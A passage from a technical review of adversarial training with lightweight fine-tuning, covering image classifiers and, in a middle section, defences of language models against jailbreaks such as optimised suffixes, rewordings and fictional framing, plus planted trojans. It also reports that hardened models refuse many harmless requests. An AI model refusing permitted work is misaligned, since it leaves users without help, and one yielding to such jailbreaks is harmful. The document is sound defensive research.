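|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| New head only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

LoRA beats full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, which supports the preservation hypothesis. But training only a new head preserves the most weights and does worse than full fine-tuning on all five. BitFit also trains very few weights, yet it ranks first or second on every dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that updates at the periphery of the network, including BitFit's, upset the balance between accuracy and robustness, but their results for BitFit contradict this.

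They also fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy, at 73%, and training only the head had the lowest, at 61%. This suggests that freezing weights is not the best way to keep broadly useful features.

Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, reach the opposite conclusion about training only the head. They consider it more robust than LoRA and the other PEFT methods they tested because its accuracy drops by fewer points under attack. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 19 tasks with 1,000 clean images each, and attacked it with five-step PGD at an L-infinity budget of about 2.5/255.

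Measuring the drop in percentage points favours models that are inaccurate to begin with. On one group of tasks, the attack lowers the accuracy of the head-only model from 35.90% to 5.13% and that of the LoRA model from 55.10% to 18.93%. The head-only model loses fewer points, but it keeps only 14% of its accuracy, while the LoRA model keeps 34%. LoRA also keeps a slightly larger share on the other two groups. Over all 19 tasks, its accuracy under attack averages 32.03%, compared with 22.95% for head-only training.

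Ruan and colleagues also varied LoRA's rank. Accuracy under PGD was 30.76% at rank 4, 29.31% at rank 16 and 33.55% at rank 64. The trend is uneven, but it doesn't support the idea that a smaller update keeps more of the backbone's robustness.

### What training against a new norm erases

Adversarial fine-tuning can also destroy robustness to other attacks. Croce and Hein took very large CIFAR-10 networks that were already robust to attacks in one norm and trained all their weights against attacks in another for three epochs. The budgets were 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

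| Original training | Further training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | None | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| L-infinity | L2 | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| L-infinity | L1 | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| L2 | None | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| L2 | L-infinity | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| L2 | L1 | 92.8% | 29.2% | 75.7% | 68.9% |

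Three epochs of L1 training removed almost half of the first network's robustness to L-infinity attacks, even though its accuracy on clean pictures rose. The fifth row is even more relevant to PEFT, where developers usually train on L-infinity attacks. The L2 network had some robustness to L1 attacks without training on them. After three epochs of L-infinity training, its L1 accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to the 8.1% of the network trained on L-infinity from the start. Its L-infinity accuracy rose by 15 points, so a developer who tested only L-infinity attacks would have missed the loss.

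The loss can be avoided. L1 training raised the first network's robustness to L2 attacks. When Croce and Hein alternated between L1 and L-infinity attacks, the same network kept 54.3% accuracy under L-infinity and reached 58.3% under L1.

Keeping the old weights in place does not guarantee that LoRA would have kept more of the old robustness. Removing the module restores the original network exactly, but while the module is active, BA can cancel part of what W₀ contributes. How much old robustness survives depends on the size and direction of BA, and adapting to a new norm may need a large one. One could test this by repeating Croce and Hein's fine-tuning with LoRA at several ranks, stopping each run at the same L1 accuracy, and measuring how much L-infinity robustness remains.

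## What do language models trained on bounded embedding perturbations show?

Researchers have trained LoRA modules in language models on attacks bounded in one norm, then attacked the models in a completely different way, a test that is missing for images. Protection carried over well to some of the new attacks and poorly to others, and many of the models also began to refuse harmless requests. These experiments show that LoRA can produce robustness that transfers, but they don't show whether it transfers better or worse than robustness from full training, because they don't compare the two methods on the same attack.

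### Training on vectors, testing on text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker who edits text can swap one token for another but can't choose anything in between. Embeddings can change by any amount, so gradient attacks such as PGD work on them much as they do on pixels.

The attacks here are mostly jailbreaks, which change a harmful request so that a safety-trained model answers it instead of refusing. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

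Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models against changes to embeddings and tested them against changes to text, a threat model not used in training. The training attack could move each token's embedding by an L2 distance of at most 5% to 30% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. If two tokens have embeddings of that average length at right angles, replacing one with the other moves the embedding by 141% of that length, or 5 to 28 times the limit. Many text attacks also add tokens, which changes to existing embeddings cannot do.

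Their main method, CAT, first takes ten gradient steps to find the embedding change δ that makes a harmful answer ŷ to a request x more likely. It then updates the weights to reduce

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(v | u)

Here f is the probability the model gives to an answer, y is a fixed one-sentence refusal, u is an ordinary request, and v is its answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third term preserves the model's usefulness, and training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

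A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples because it compares the model with its original version, f₀:

h = log [ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log [ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

It minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, at which the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times what it was in the original model. The loss rises again when h exceeds the target, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

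Both methods train LoRA modules in all the linear layers.

### Suffixes and rewordings

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the end of a request, AutoDAN searches for more natural-looking jailbreaks, and PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request. Each cell below gives the rate before and after adversarial training.

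| Model | Method | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 25% / 5% | 12.5% / 2.5% | 40% / 40% | 97.5% / 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 25% / 0% | 12.5% / 0% | 40% / 0% | 97.5% / 90% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 70% / 5% | 12.5% / 5% | 27.5% / 15% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 70% / 17.5% | 12.5% / 5% | 27.5% / 12.5% | 100% / 100% |
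| Mistral 7B | CAT | 87.5% / 17.5% | 65% / 0% | 90% / 77.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 75% / 5% | 60% / 0% | 87.5% / 10% | 100% / 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 42.5% / 5% | 10% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 97.5% / 95% |

CAT's protection transferred much better to added suffixes (GCG) than to rewording (PAIR). Averaged over the five CAT models, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 7.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 49% to 28.5%. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT did not reduce PAIR's success rate.

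The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each request changes the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The average drop under GCG is still far too large to be due to chance.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the control experiment that *Elytra* lacks, fine-tuning Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but without embedding attacks. GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, so the embedding attacks account for the gain in robustness to GCG. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because gradient attacks on the embeddings broke every model once they removed the budget.

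Training with a single attack step cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. There was no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that can follow one-step training of image classifiers, although GCG was the only attack in this test.

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that a model's loss under embedding attacks reliably indicates its robustness to text attacks, because that loss had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with just four data points, all versions of Gemma. The correlation also doesn't cover PAIR, which was much harder to defend against.

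### When the attacker can try several attacks

*MixAT* (2025) tests several of these defences against a wider range of attacks. It reports the percentage of requests for which at least one of seven attacks gets a harmful answer. Subtracting this percentage from 100% gives the equivalent of union accuracy. The table shows some results for Zephyr 7B. PAP and TAP reword requests, as PAIR does, and "human" refers to jailbreaks that people wrote. XSTest consists of harmless questions that look harmful.

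| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Either one (DualAT) | 2.5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both together (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |

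CAT looks much weaker when the attacker can try all seven attacks on each request. The attacks have an average success rate of 20%, but for 70% of the requests, at least one attack works. PAIR's success rate is also higher than in the original paper (42.5% compared with 10%), probably because the two teams ran or judged the attack differently.

Each kind of training protects best against attacks similar to those it uses. CAT works well against optimised suffixes but lets through about 40% of the rewordings. Training on rewordings nearly stops PAP and TAP, but GCG still succeeds on more than half the requests. Embedding changes and suffixes both use gradients or similar optimisation to push the model towards a particular answer, though they have little in common as text. A rewording instead changes how the request is presented.

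On Llama 3 8B, *MixAT* finds that CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but did not reduce TAP's or PAIR's. The rate at which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 90% to 82.5%, so CAT gave little protection against an attacker who could try several methods.

MixAT, the new method in the same paper, rewords a request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings and B(ε) is the L2 ball, its training set is

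{ x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), δ ∈ B(ε) }

DualAT trains on either a rewording or an embedding change at each step, whereas MixAT combines the two. Combining them lowered the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded from 22.5% to 15%. MixAT had trained on PAP's rewordings, so TAP and PAIR, which also reword prompts, were new algorithms but not a new kind of change. GCG's suffixes are the better test of transfer, and MixAT did no better than DualAT against them.

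The attacks in these comparisons put the whole request in one message, so the results don't measure resistance to an attacker who builds up to a harmful request over several turns.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, so success rates need a test on harmless requests alongside them.

How often the CAT version of Zephyr refuses harmless requests depends heavily on the test. It answered almost all of the 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, such as a request for a story. It refused 217 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions (3.8%), while the original model refused none. On XSTest, it answered only about half the questions. It may appear robust to attacks partly because it is quicker to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

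Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar problem in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but the model answered only 42.5% of their harmless requests. It had partly learned to refuse a style of phrasing. When the team reworded harmful requests politely, without optimising them, 12.5% succeeded.

MixAT answered more of the XSTest questions than CAT did and was much harder to jailbreak, so robustness doesn't require as much over-refusal as CAT showed. But MixAT still refused about a quarter of the questions, compared with about 1% for the original model.

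### Attacks on hidden activations

Instead of changing the embeddings, the training attack can change the numbers that the model computes in a later layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f and a later part g. Ordinary adversarial training maximises L(g(f(x + δ)), y) over δ, while the latent version maximises

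L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

A real attacker has no access to the hidden layer. The hope is that later layers represent more abstract features, so a small change to them may imitate failures that are hard to find by searching inputs.

Casper and colleagues tested this on failures absent from the training, including trojans, which are hidden triggers they had planted in the models with poisoned training data. Their paper does not mention LoRA, so it is evidence about the choice of attack, not about PEFT.

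For text, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries and tested it on misleading examples written by people. Latent training improved the trade-off between clean and robust performance only 1.1% more than embedding training. In Llama 2 7B, latent training removed trojans better than embedding training with one fine-tuning dataset and worse with another. Some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

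The gain was much larger for images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one epoch and tested it on 18 of the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, none of which were norm attacks. Latent training improved the trade-off by 68% more than training on altered images did. Most checkpoints from ordinary adversarial training were less robust to these attacks than the network was before fine-tuning. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against such attacks, so a short fine-tuning run may not give the benefit of full training.

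*MixAT* tests two versions of latent training made for language models against jailbreaks. On Zephyr, at least one attack worked on 97.5% of requests with the first version and 52.5% with the second. The more robust version again refused more, answering only 38.4% of XSTest compared with 93.2% for the other.

### Longer attacks than those used in training

The number of tokens that a suffix attack adds is a kind of budget. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how well training on short suffixes protects against long ones. They generated the training suffixes with GCG, not by perturbing embeddings within a ball, so the study tests robustness to a larger budget and new algorithms. They trained LoRA modules on the query and key matrices of the attention layers.

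Their theory uses a much simpler model, a single linear attention layer that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The attacker adds M examples to the end of the input and can shift each by a limited L2 distance. If training uses M_train such examples and the test uses M_test, the error under attack is at most of the order of

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where N is the number of clean examples and d is the number of values in each. Doubling the training length divides the last term by 16, and quadrupling the test length multiplies it by 16, so the two changes cancel out. To keep the bound at the same order, the training length therefore has to grow only with the square root of the test length.

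The bound is an upper limit for a toy model in which training updates every weight, so it doesn't show that a low-rank update is sufficient. It also omits constant factors, so a developer can't use it to calculate whether training on 11-token suffixes will protect against 120-token ones.

To test the prediction, Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion weights on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens reduced the success rates of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Under GCG, the correlation between success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 in all five models. This supports the general pattern that attacks succeed more often as test length rises and less often as training length rises. It is weak evidence for the square root, since many other measures that follow the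 same pattern would also correlate with the success rate.

With two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was statistically significant for only some of the models. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones. Attacks without suffixes gave even more varied results:

| Length of training suffix | PAIR, Vicuna 7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B |
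|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scene, stopped working entirely. PAIR became less successful. Training on longer suffixes extended protection to longer suffix attacks, but didn't reduce PAIR's success any further.

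### Typing errors and other dialects

*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) directly compares PEFT with full fine-tuning, which the jailbreak papers do not, but it tests ordinary errors instead of attacks. Its method, SDBN, takes one gradient step within a small L-infinity ball around the embeddings and trains on the result. The paper applies SDBN to DeBERTa-v3, a text classifier, on a small part of Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers. The test inputs had words deleted, swapped or replaced.

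The table gives the gain in accuracy over the same type of fine-tuning without SDBN. The last column averages the gains under the three kinds of noise.

| Trained weights | Gain on clean text | Average gain on noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 points | 18.2 points |
| Biases only (BitFit) | 16.0 points | 11.8 points |
| Adapters | 13.3 points | 8.5 points |
| All weights | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |

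Cohen and colleagues suggest that the adversarial signal is more effective in a small set of weights, while full tuning overfits to it. But every method gained more on clean text than on noisy text, which suggests a simpler explanation, that SDBN mainly helped the models learn the task. The PEFT models may have had more left to learn than the fully tuned one, but the comparison reports only gains, not starting accuracies.

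Other results fit this explanation. With a BERT classifier and LoRA on Banking77, SDBN raised clean accuracy from 36.29% to 43.30% when training used 5% of the data, but only from 91.56% to 91.77% when training used all the data.

These errors are much easier to resist than an attack because, like blur or noise in pictures, they aren't chosen to do the most harm. Suppose a model fails on a ten-word sentence only when one particular word is missing. Deleting one word at random causes an error 10% of the time, but an attacker who can try every word always succeeds.

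Training on bounded embedding perturbations barely helped with changes that move embeddings far beyond the bound. For example, deleting a letter from "card" gives "crd", which the tokenizer splits into "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are quite different from that of "card". On a task about relations between words, accuracy with deleted letters was 60.67% for plain LoRA and 60.84% with SDBN. A version also trained on spelling errors reached 65.14%, but those errors included deleted letters, so the test did not measure transfer to an unseen change.

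Cohen and colleagues also tested changes of domain. They trained some LoRA classifiers on 270 sentences in Egyptian Arabic and tested them on other dialects. They trained others on 77 examples from fiction and tested them on other genres. SDBN did better than plain LoRA in both cases. These tests did not include full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether training fewer weights helps when the domain changes.

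### Lessons for image models

Xhonneux and colleagues show that a LoRA module trained on embedding perturbations within a norm ball can protect a model against attacks far outside it. A low-rank update can therefore be large enough for robustness to transfer. It is reasonable to look for similar transfer in image models, for example from training on L-infinity perturbations to attacks that use stickers.

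The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to image classifiers. A language model can resist every jailbreak in these tests by refusing, and CAT trains it to give the same one-sentence refusal each time. An image classifier has to find the correct class for each altered picture. The language models also had some ability to refuse harmful requests before adversarial training, and LoRA could strengthen it. The ordinary ViT-B that Yuan and colleagues adapted started with no robustness to PGD.

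PGD is also a stronger attack than GCG because it can follow exact gradients through continuous pixel values, while GCG has to search among discrete tokens, which is slower and more likely to miss a change that would succeed. A low GCG success rate is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than high accuracy under a well-run PGD attack.

The testing methods transfer more easily than the numerical results. A LoRA image model that resists L2 attacks may still fail on rotations, much as CAT resists suffixes but not rewordings. Testers therefore need attacks from several families and a control run without attacks, like the one Xhonneux and colleagues did.

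## Can lightweight fine-tuning be made to cover threats it has not seen?

A developer who wants wider protection can add more threats to the training or change the training so that the model also resists unseen threats. Adding threats works well, and can take as little as one more epoch for a network that already resists attacks bounded in one norm. Protection against unseen threats has also improved, but accuracy under the worst of several unseen attacks remains low, and clean accuracy usually falls. Most of the evidence comes from training that updates every weight.

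### Several norms in a few epochs

The obvious way to train a network to resist L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks is to run all three on every training picture and train on the most harmful result. This method, MAX, takes about three times as long as training on one norm. Croce and Hein propose Extreme norm Adversarial Training (E-AT), which runs either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each batch. They argue geometrically that robustness to these two norms should also give robustness to L2, which lies between them. They also found that the L2 attack was almost never the most harmful of the three during MAX training.

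For each batch, E-AT picks L1 or L-infinity at random. The probability of picking norm p is

errₚ / (err₁ + err∞)

where errₚ is the network's recent average error under attacks in that norm. If a network fails on 92% of pictures under L1 attacks and 52% under L-infinity attacks, 64% of the next batches use L1. The share moves towards a half as the two errors become more equal.

The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that was first trained on L-infinity attacks and then trained for three more epochs. SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

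| Further training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

E-AT matches MAX in a third of the time. Fine-tuning with E-AT for three epochs takes eight minutes on one graphics card, while training with it from random weights for 80 epochs takes about three and a half hours and reaches practically the same union accuracy (42.4%). Fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by one point and accuracy under L-infinity attacks by about four points.

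Accuracy under L2 attacks rose by eight points without any L2 training. This transfer is mild, because L2 lies between the two trained norms, and it depends on the attack budgets. On MNIST, protection should extend to L2 changes of up to about 1.7 according to the geometric argument, but the test budget is 2. At that budget, E-AT reached 56.4% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which trains on them.

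The method also works on larger problems. One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, which takes about 13.5 hours, raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

All these networks had already been trained to be robust to one norm, and that training also took compute. Croce and Hein also tried E-AT on an ordinary ResNet-18. The results below come from single runs.

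| Starting network | Epochs of E-AT | No attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to L-infinity | 3 | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| Robust to L-infinity | 15 | 84.6% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 66.6% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary | 15 | 76.0% | 40.0% |

The ordinary network nearly catches up in robustness after 15 epochs, but its clean accuracy drops 18 points from 94.4%. PEFT could have the same problem, since most PEFT experiments start from ordinary backbones. A large pretrained transformer may do better than a ResNet-18, since FullLoRA made an ordinary ViT-B robust to L-infinity attacks and kept 87% clean accuracy.

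### Averaging networks trained on different norms

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, avoid training on several threats at once. They start with one robust network, make copies, fine-tune each copy on a different norm, and then average the weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The result, a "model soup", is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies. By changing w₁, w₂ and w₃, a developer can trade robustness to one norm for robustness to another without further training. Averaging makes sense only if each weight has a similar function in every copy, which is why the copies share a starting point.

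On CIFAR-10, the best soup of a large convolutional network had a union accuracy of 42.0% over the three norms, compared with 47.2% for MAX. That soup contained only the L-infinity and L1 copies, which fits the idea behind E-AT.

A soup can also adapt to new kinds of images. Croce and colleagues mixed four ViT-B copies, three robust to different norms and one fine-tuned on clean images. They tested the soups on ImageNet and seven variants, including sketches and corrupted images. For each of these eight test sets, they tried 460 mixtures on at most 1,280 labelled examples and kept the best.

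| Model | Average accuracy over eight test sets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.84% |
| L-infinity training | 56.09% |
| One soup for all test sets | 59.46% |
| A separate soup for each test set | 64.24% |

About 100 labelled pictures were enough to choose a good mixture. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, the chosen soup scored 67.03%, compared with 30.47% for the ordinary network. The best mixtures on these pictures gave the copy fine-tuned on clean pictures a weight of −0.4, which subtracted some of what that copy had learned.

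The developer can adapt the model this way only after the new pictures appear, because it requires labelled examples of them. The team says that soups could adapt quickly to unseen attacks, but none of the eight test sets involved an attacker. An attacker would respond to the new mixture by attacking it directly, and the test sets don't measure how well it would withstand that.

LoRA would make soups cheap to store, since the copies could share one frozen backbone and differ only in their modules. A layer would then compute with

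W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

The developer has to average the products here. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately, with equal weights, gives

¼ (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

and the last two terms combine halves of different modules that never trained together. A second difficulty is the starting point. The short fine-tuning that produces the copies does not work well from an ordinary network, so LoRA modules on an ordinary backbone would each have to create robustness from nothing, perhaps in incompatible ways.

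### HyperAT merges training methods, not threats

HyperAT, a method from Lv and colleagues, merges LoRA modules on ViT-B. A second, smaller network, called a hypernetwork, generates the modules' weights from numbers that identify a training method, a layer and a position within the layer. For each batch, HyperAT picks one of four training methods at random, generates the modules for that method, attacks the resulting model and updates the hypernetwork. The four methods share most of the hypernetwork, so training with one can improve results with the others. At the end, HyperAT averages the four sets of modules into one. A variant, HyperAT+, learns how much weight to give each set in each layer.

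The four methods are standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and DKL. They use different losses, but all train on L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the same threat model used in the tests. Merging them therefore doesn't add a new threat model to the training.

Even within that ball, most of the gain may come from one ingredient. These are results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with LoRA at rank 16:

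| Method | Trained weights | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, standard adversarial training | 85.15 million | 87.22% | 48.55% |
| LoRA, standard adversarial training | 9.36 million | 87.87% | 47.25% |
| LoRA, DKL | 9.36 million | 83.45% | 50.40% |
| Average of four separately trained LoRAs | 4 × 9.36 million | 88.76% | 46.70% |
| HyperAT | 18.26 million | 85.54% | 50.29% |
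| HyperAT+ | 18.26 million | 85.96% | 50.47% |

A single LoRA trained with DKL is as robust as HyperAT under AutoAttack and has half as many trainable weights, but its clean accuracy is two points lower.

The fourth row is more useful for anyone who hopes to train one LoRA per norm and average them. Averaging the four separately trained modules produces a model that is less robust than any of them alone (the least robust scores 47.18%), although its clean accuracy is the highest in the table. Averaging seems to have cancelled part of what made each module robust. *Elytra* had a similar problem when it averaged modules trained on different attacks. HyperAT avoids it, presumably because the shared hypernetwork keeps the modules compatible. The design would allow each specialist to be trained on a different norm, but Lv and colleagues did not try this.

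### Adding attacks as they appear

A company may deploy a model that resists every attack the company knows about and then learn of a new one. Dai and colleagues studied this case in 2025 under the name continual robust training. In their setting, the defender tolerates a fairly high loss under a new attack for a grace period after it appears, but the loss must then be low under every attack known so far.

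They trained networks for 100 epochs on a first attack, then fine-tuned for 10 epochs each time they introduced another, apparently updating all the weights. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone reduced robustness to the old ones. The alternatives replay old attacks during fine-tuning. One extends E-AT's sampling rule to any list of attacks, sampling the attack with the highest recent error most often.

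To both stages they added a penalty:

λ · max over x′ ∈ C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here C(x) contains the changes that the current attack allows, h gives the class scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large shifts in the scores under any allowed change, even when the predicted class stays the same. It was motivated by the paper's bound on the difference between losses under two attacks.

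Union accuracy over L2, StAdv (small spatial shifts) and ReColor (colour changes) was 5.48 points higher with the penalty than without it. A version that takes less compute measures how far random noise moves the scores instead of searching for the worst change. This version helped the first stage generalise to unseen attacks, but the full penalty was necessary in fine-tuning, where it raised union accuracy by up to 7.85 points.

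The first stage of this approach has to give some protection against an attack nobody has seen, and the later stages add that attack to the training. With LoRA, the later stages could instead freeze the old modules and add a new one for each attack. *Elytra* did this for traffic signs, but its attacks apparently didn't account for the modules, so its figures can't show that the old protection survived.

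### Training on changes that people barely notice

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, starts from the idea that an attacker wants changes that people will overlook. It replaces the norm ball with the set

{ x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε }

where φ(x) stands for the internal activations of a separate image network. Distances between such activations match human judgements of similarity better than distances between colour values do. The set includes small colour changes, slight shifts and mild recolouring all at once.

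How far PAT protects against unseen threats depends partly on how "unseen" is defined. Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the perceptual set contains a large part of the threat models on which researchers test PAT. So although the StAdv algorithm is new to PAT, many of the changes it makes are already in that set.

The same team added its own penalty, variation regularisation, which is the variation from their bound, measured here on the class scores. λ again sets its strength. The 2025 penalty compares an altered picture with the original, while this one compares two altered versions of the same picture, and PGD searches for both together. The original is one of the permitted versions, so the variation is at least as large as the maximum in the 2025 penalty and, by the triangle inequality, at most twice as large.

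The table compares PAT with and without the penalty for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The union covers L-infinity (8/255), L2 (1.0), StAdv and ReColor. LPA is a strong attack that searches the perceptual set with a budget of 0.5.

| Training budget | λ | No attack | L-infinity | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
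| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

With a budget of 1, PAT keeps 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that leaves most L-infinity networks with less than 5%. However, its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The smaller budget reduces clean accuracy much less but gives almost no protection against StAdv.

The first row also shows that PAT is weak within its own threat model. The network trained on perceptual changes of up to 0.5, yet it is only 2.2% accurate under LPA with the same bound. The training attack evidently missed most of the harmful changes within that bound, just as FGSM did in the L-infinity ball. Adding the penalty raises accuracy under LPA to 29.7% and union accuracy to 24.9%, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy under L-infinity attacks by seven points.

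### The same penalty with ordinary norm attacks

Variation regularisation also works with norm attacks, where the test threats are more clearly different from those used in training. In the next table, a picture counts as correct in the columns after the first accuracy column only if the network also resists the trained threat. The last column covers L-infinity at 12/255, L2 at 1.0, StAdv, ReColor and the trained threat together. All the networks are ResNet-18s.

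| Dataset, trained threat | λ | No attack | Trained threat | L-infinity, 12/255 | StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 (0.5) | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (0.5) | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (8/255) | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (8/255) | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
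| CIFAR-100, L-infinity (8/255) | 0 | 54.94% | 22.74% | 12.61% | 3.99% | 2.42% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity (8/255) | 0.2 | 48.97% | 25.04% | 16.48% | 4.96% | 3.48% |

The second row is the best evidence in this group that a network can gain robustness to an unseen kind of change. Accuracy under StAdv rises from less than 1% to 34.40% with no spatial attack in training, and clean accuracy falls by only 3.3 points. With L-infinity training, the gain is smaller and clean accuracy falls by ten points. On CIFAR-100, the penalty barely helps against StAdv.

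A developer who measured only accuracy against the trained threat would miss all of this, because that accuracy hardly changes. Choosing λ is also a problem, because the value ranges from 0.1 to 1 across the networks that Dai and colleagues report, and a developer can't tune it on attacks that don't exist yet.

### Patches, fog and snow after multi-norm training

Training on more norms may itself protect against threats outside those norms. Croce and Hein tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Three are an L0 attack that recolours at most 18 pixels, a 5-by-5-pixel patch, and a frame one pixel wide around the image. The other five are adversarial fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic distortion and JPEG changes. The networks are WideResNet-28-10s, apparently trained from random weights rather than fine-tuned, except for PAT, which uses a ResNet-50.

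| Attack | Ordinary | L-infinity | L1 | PAT | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.6% | 79.1% |
| L0 | 0.1% | 7.3% | 40.9% | 23.3% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 41.3% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
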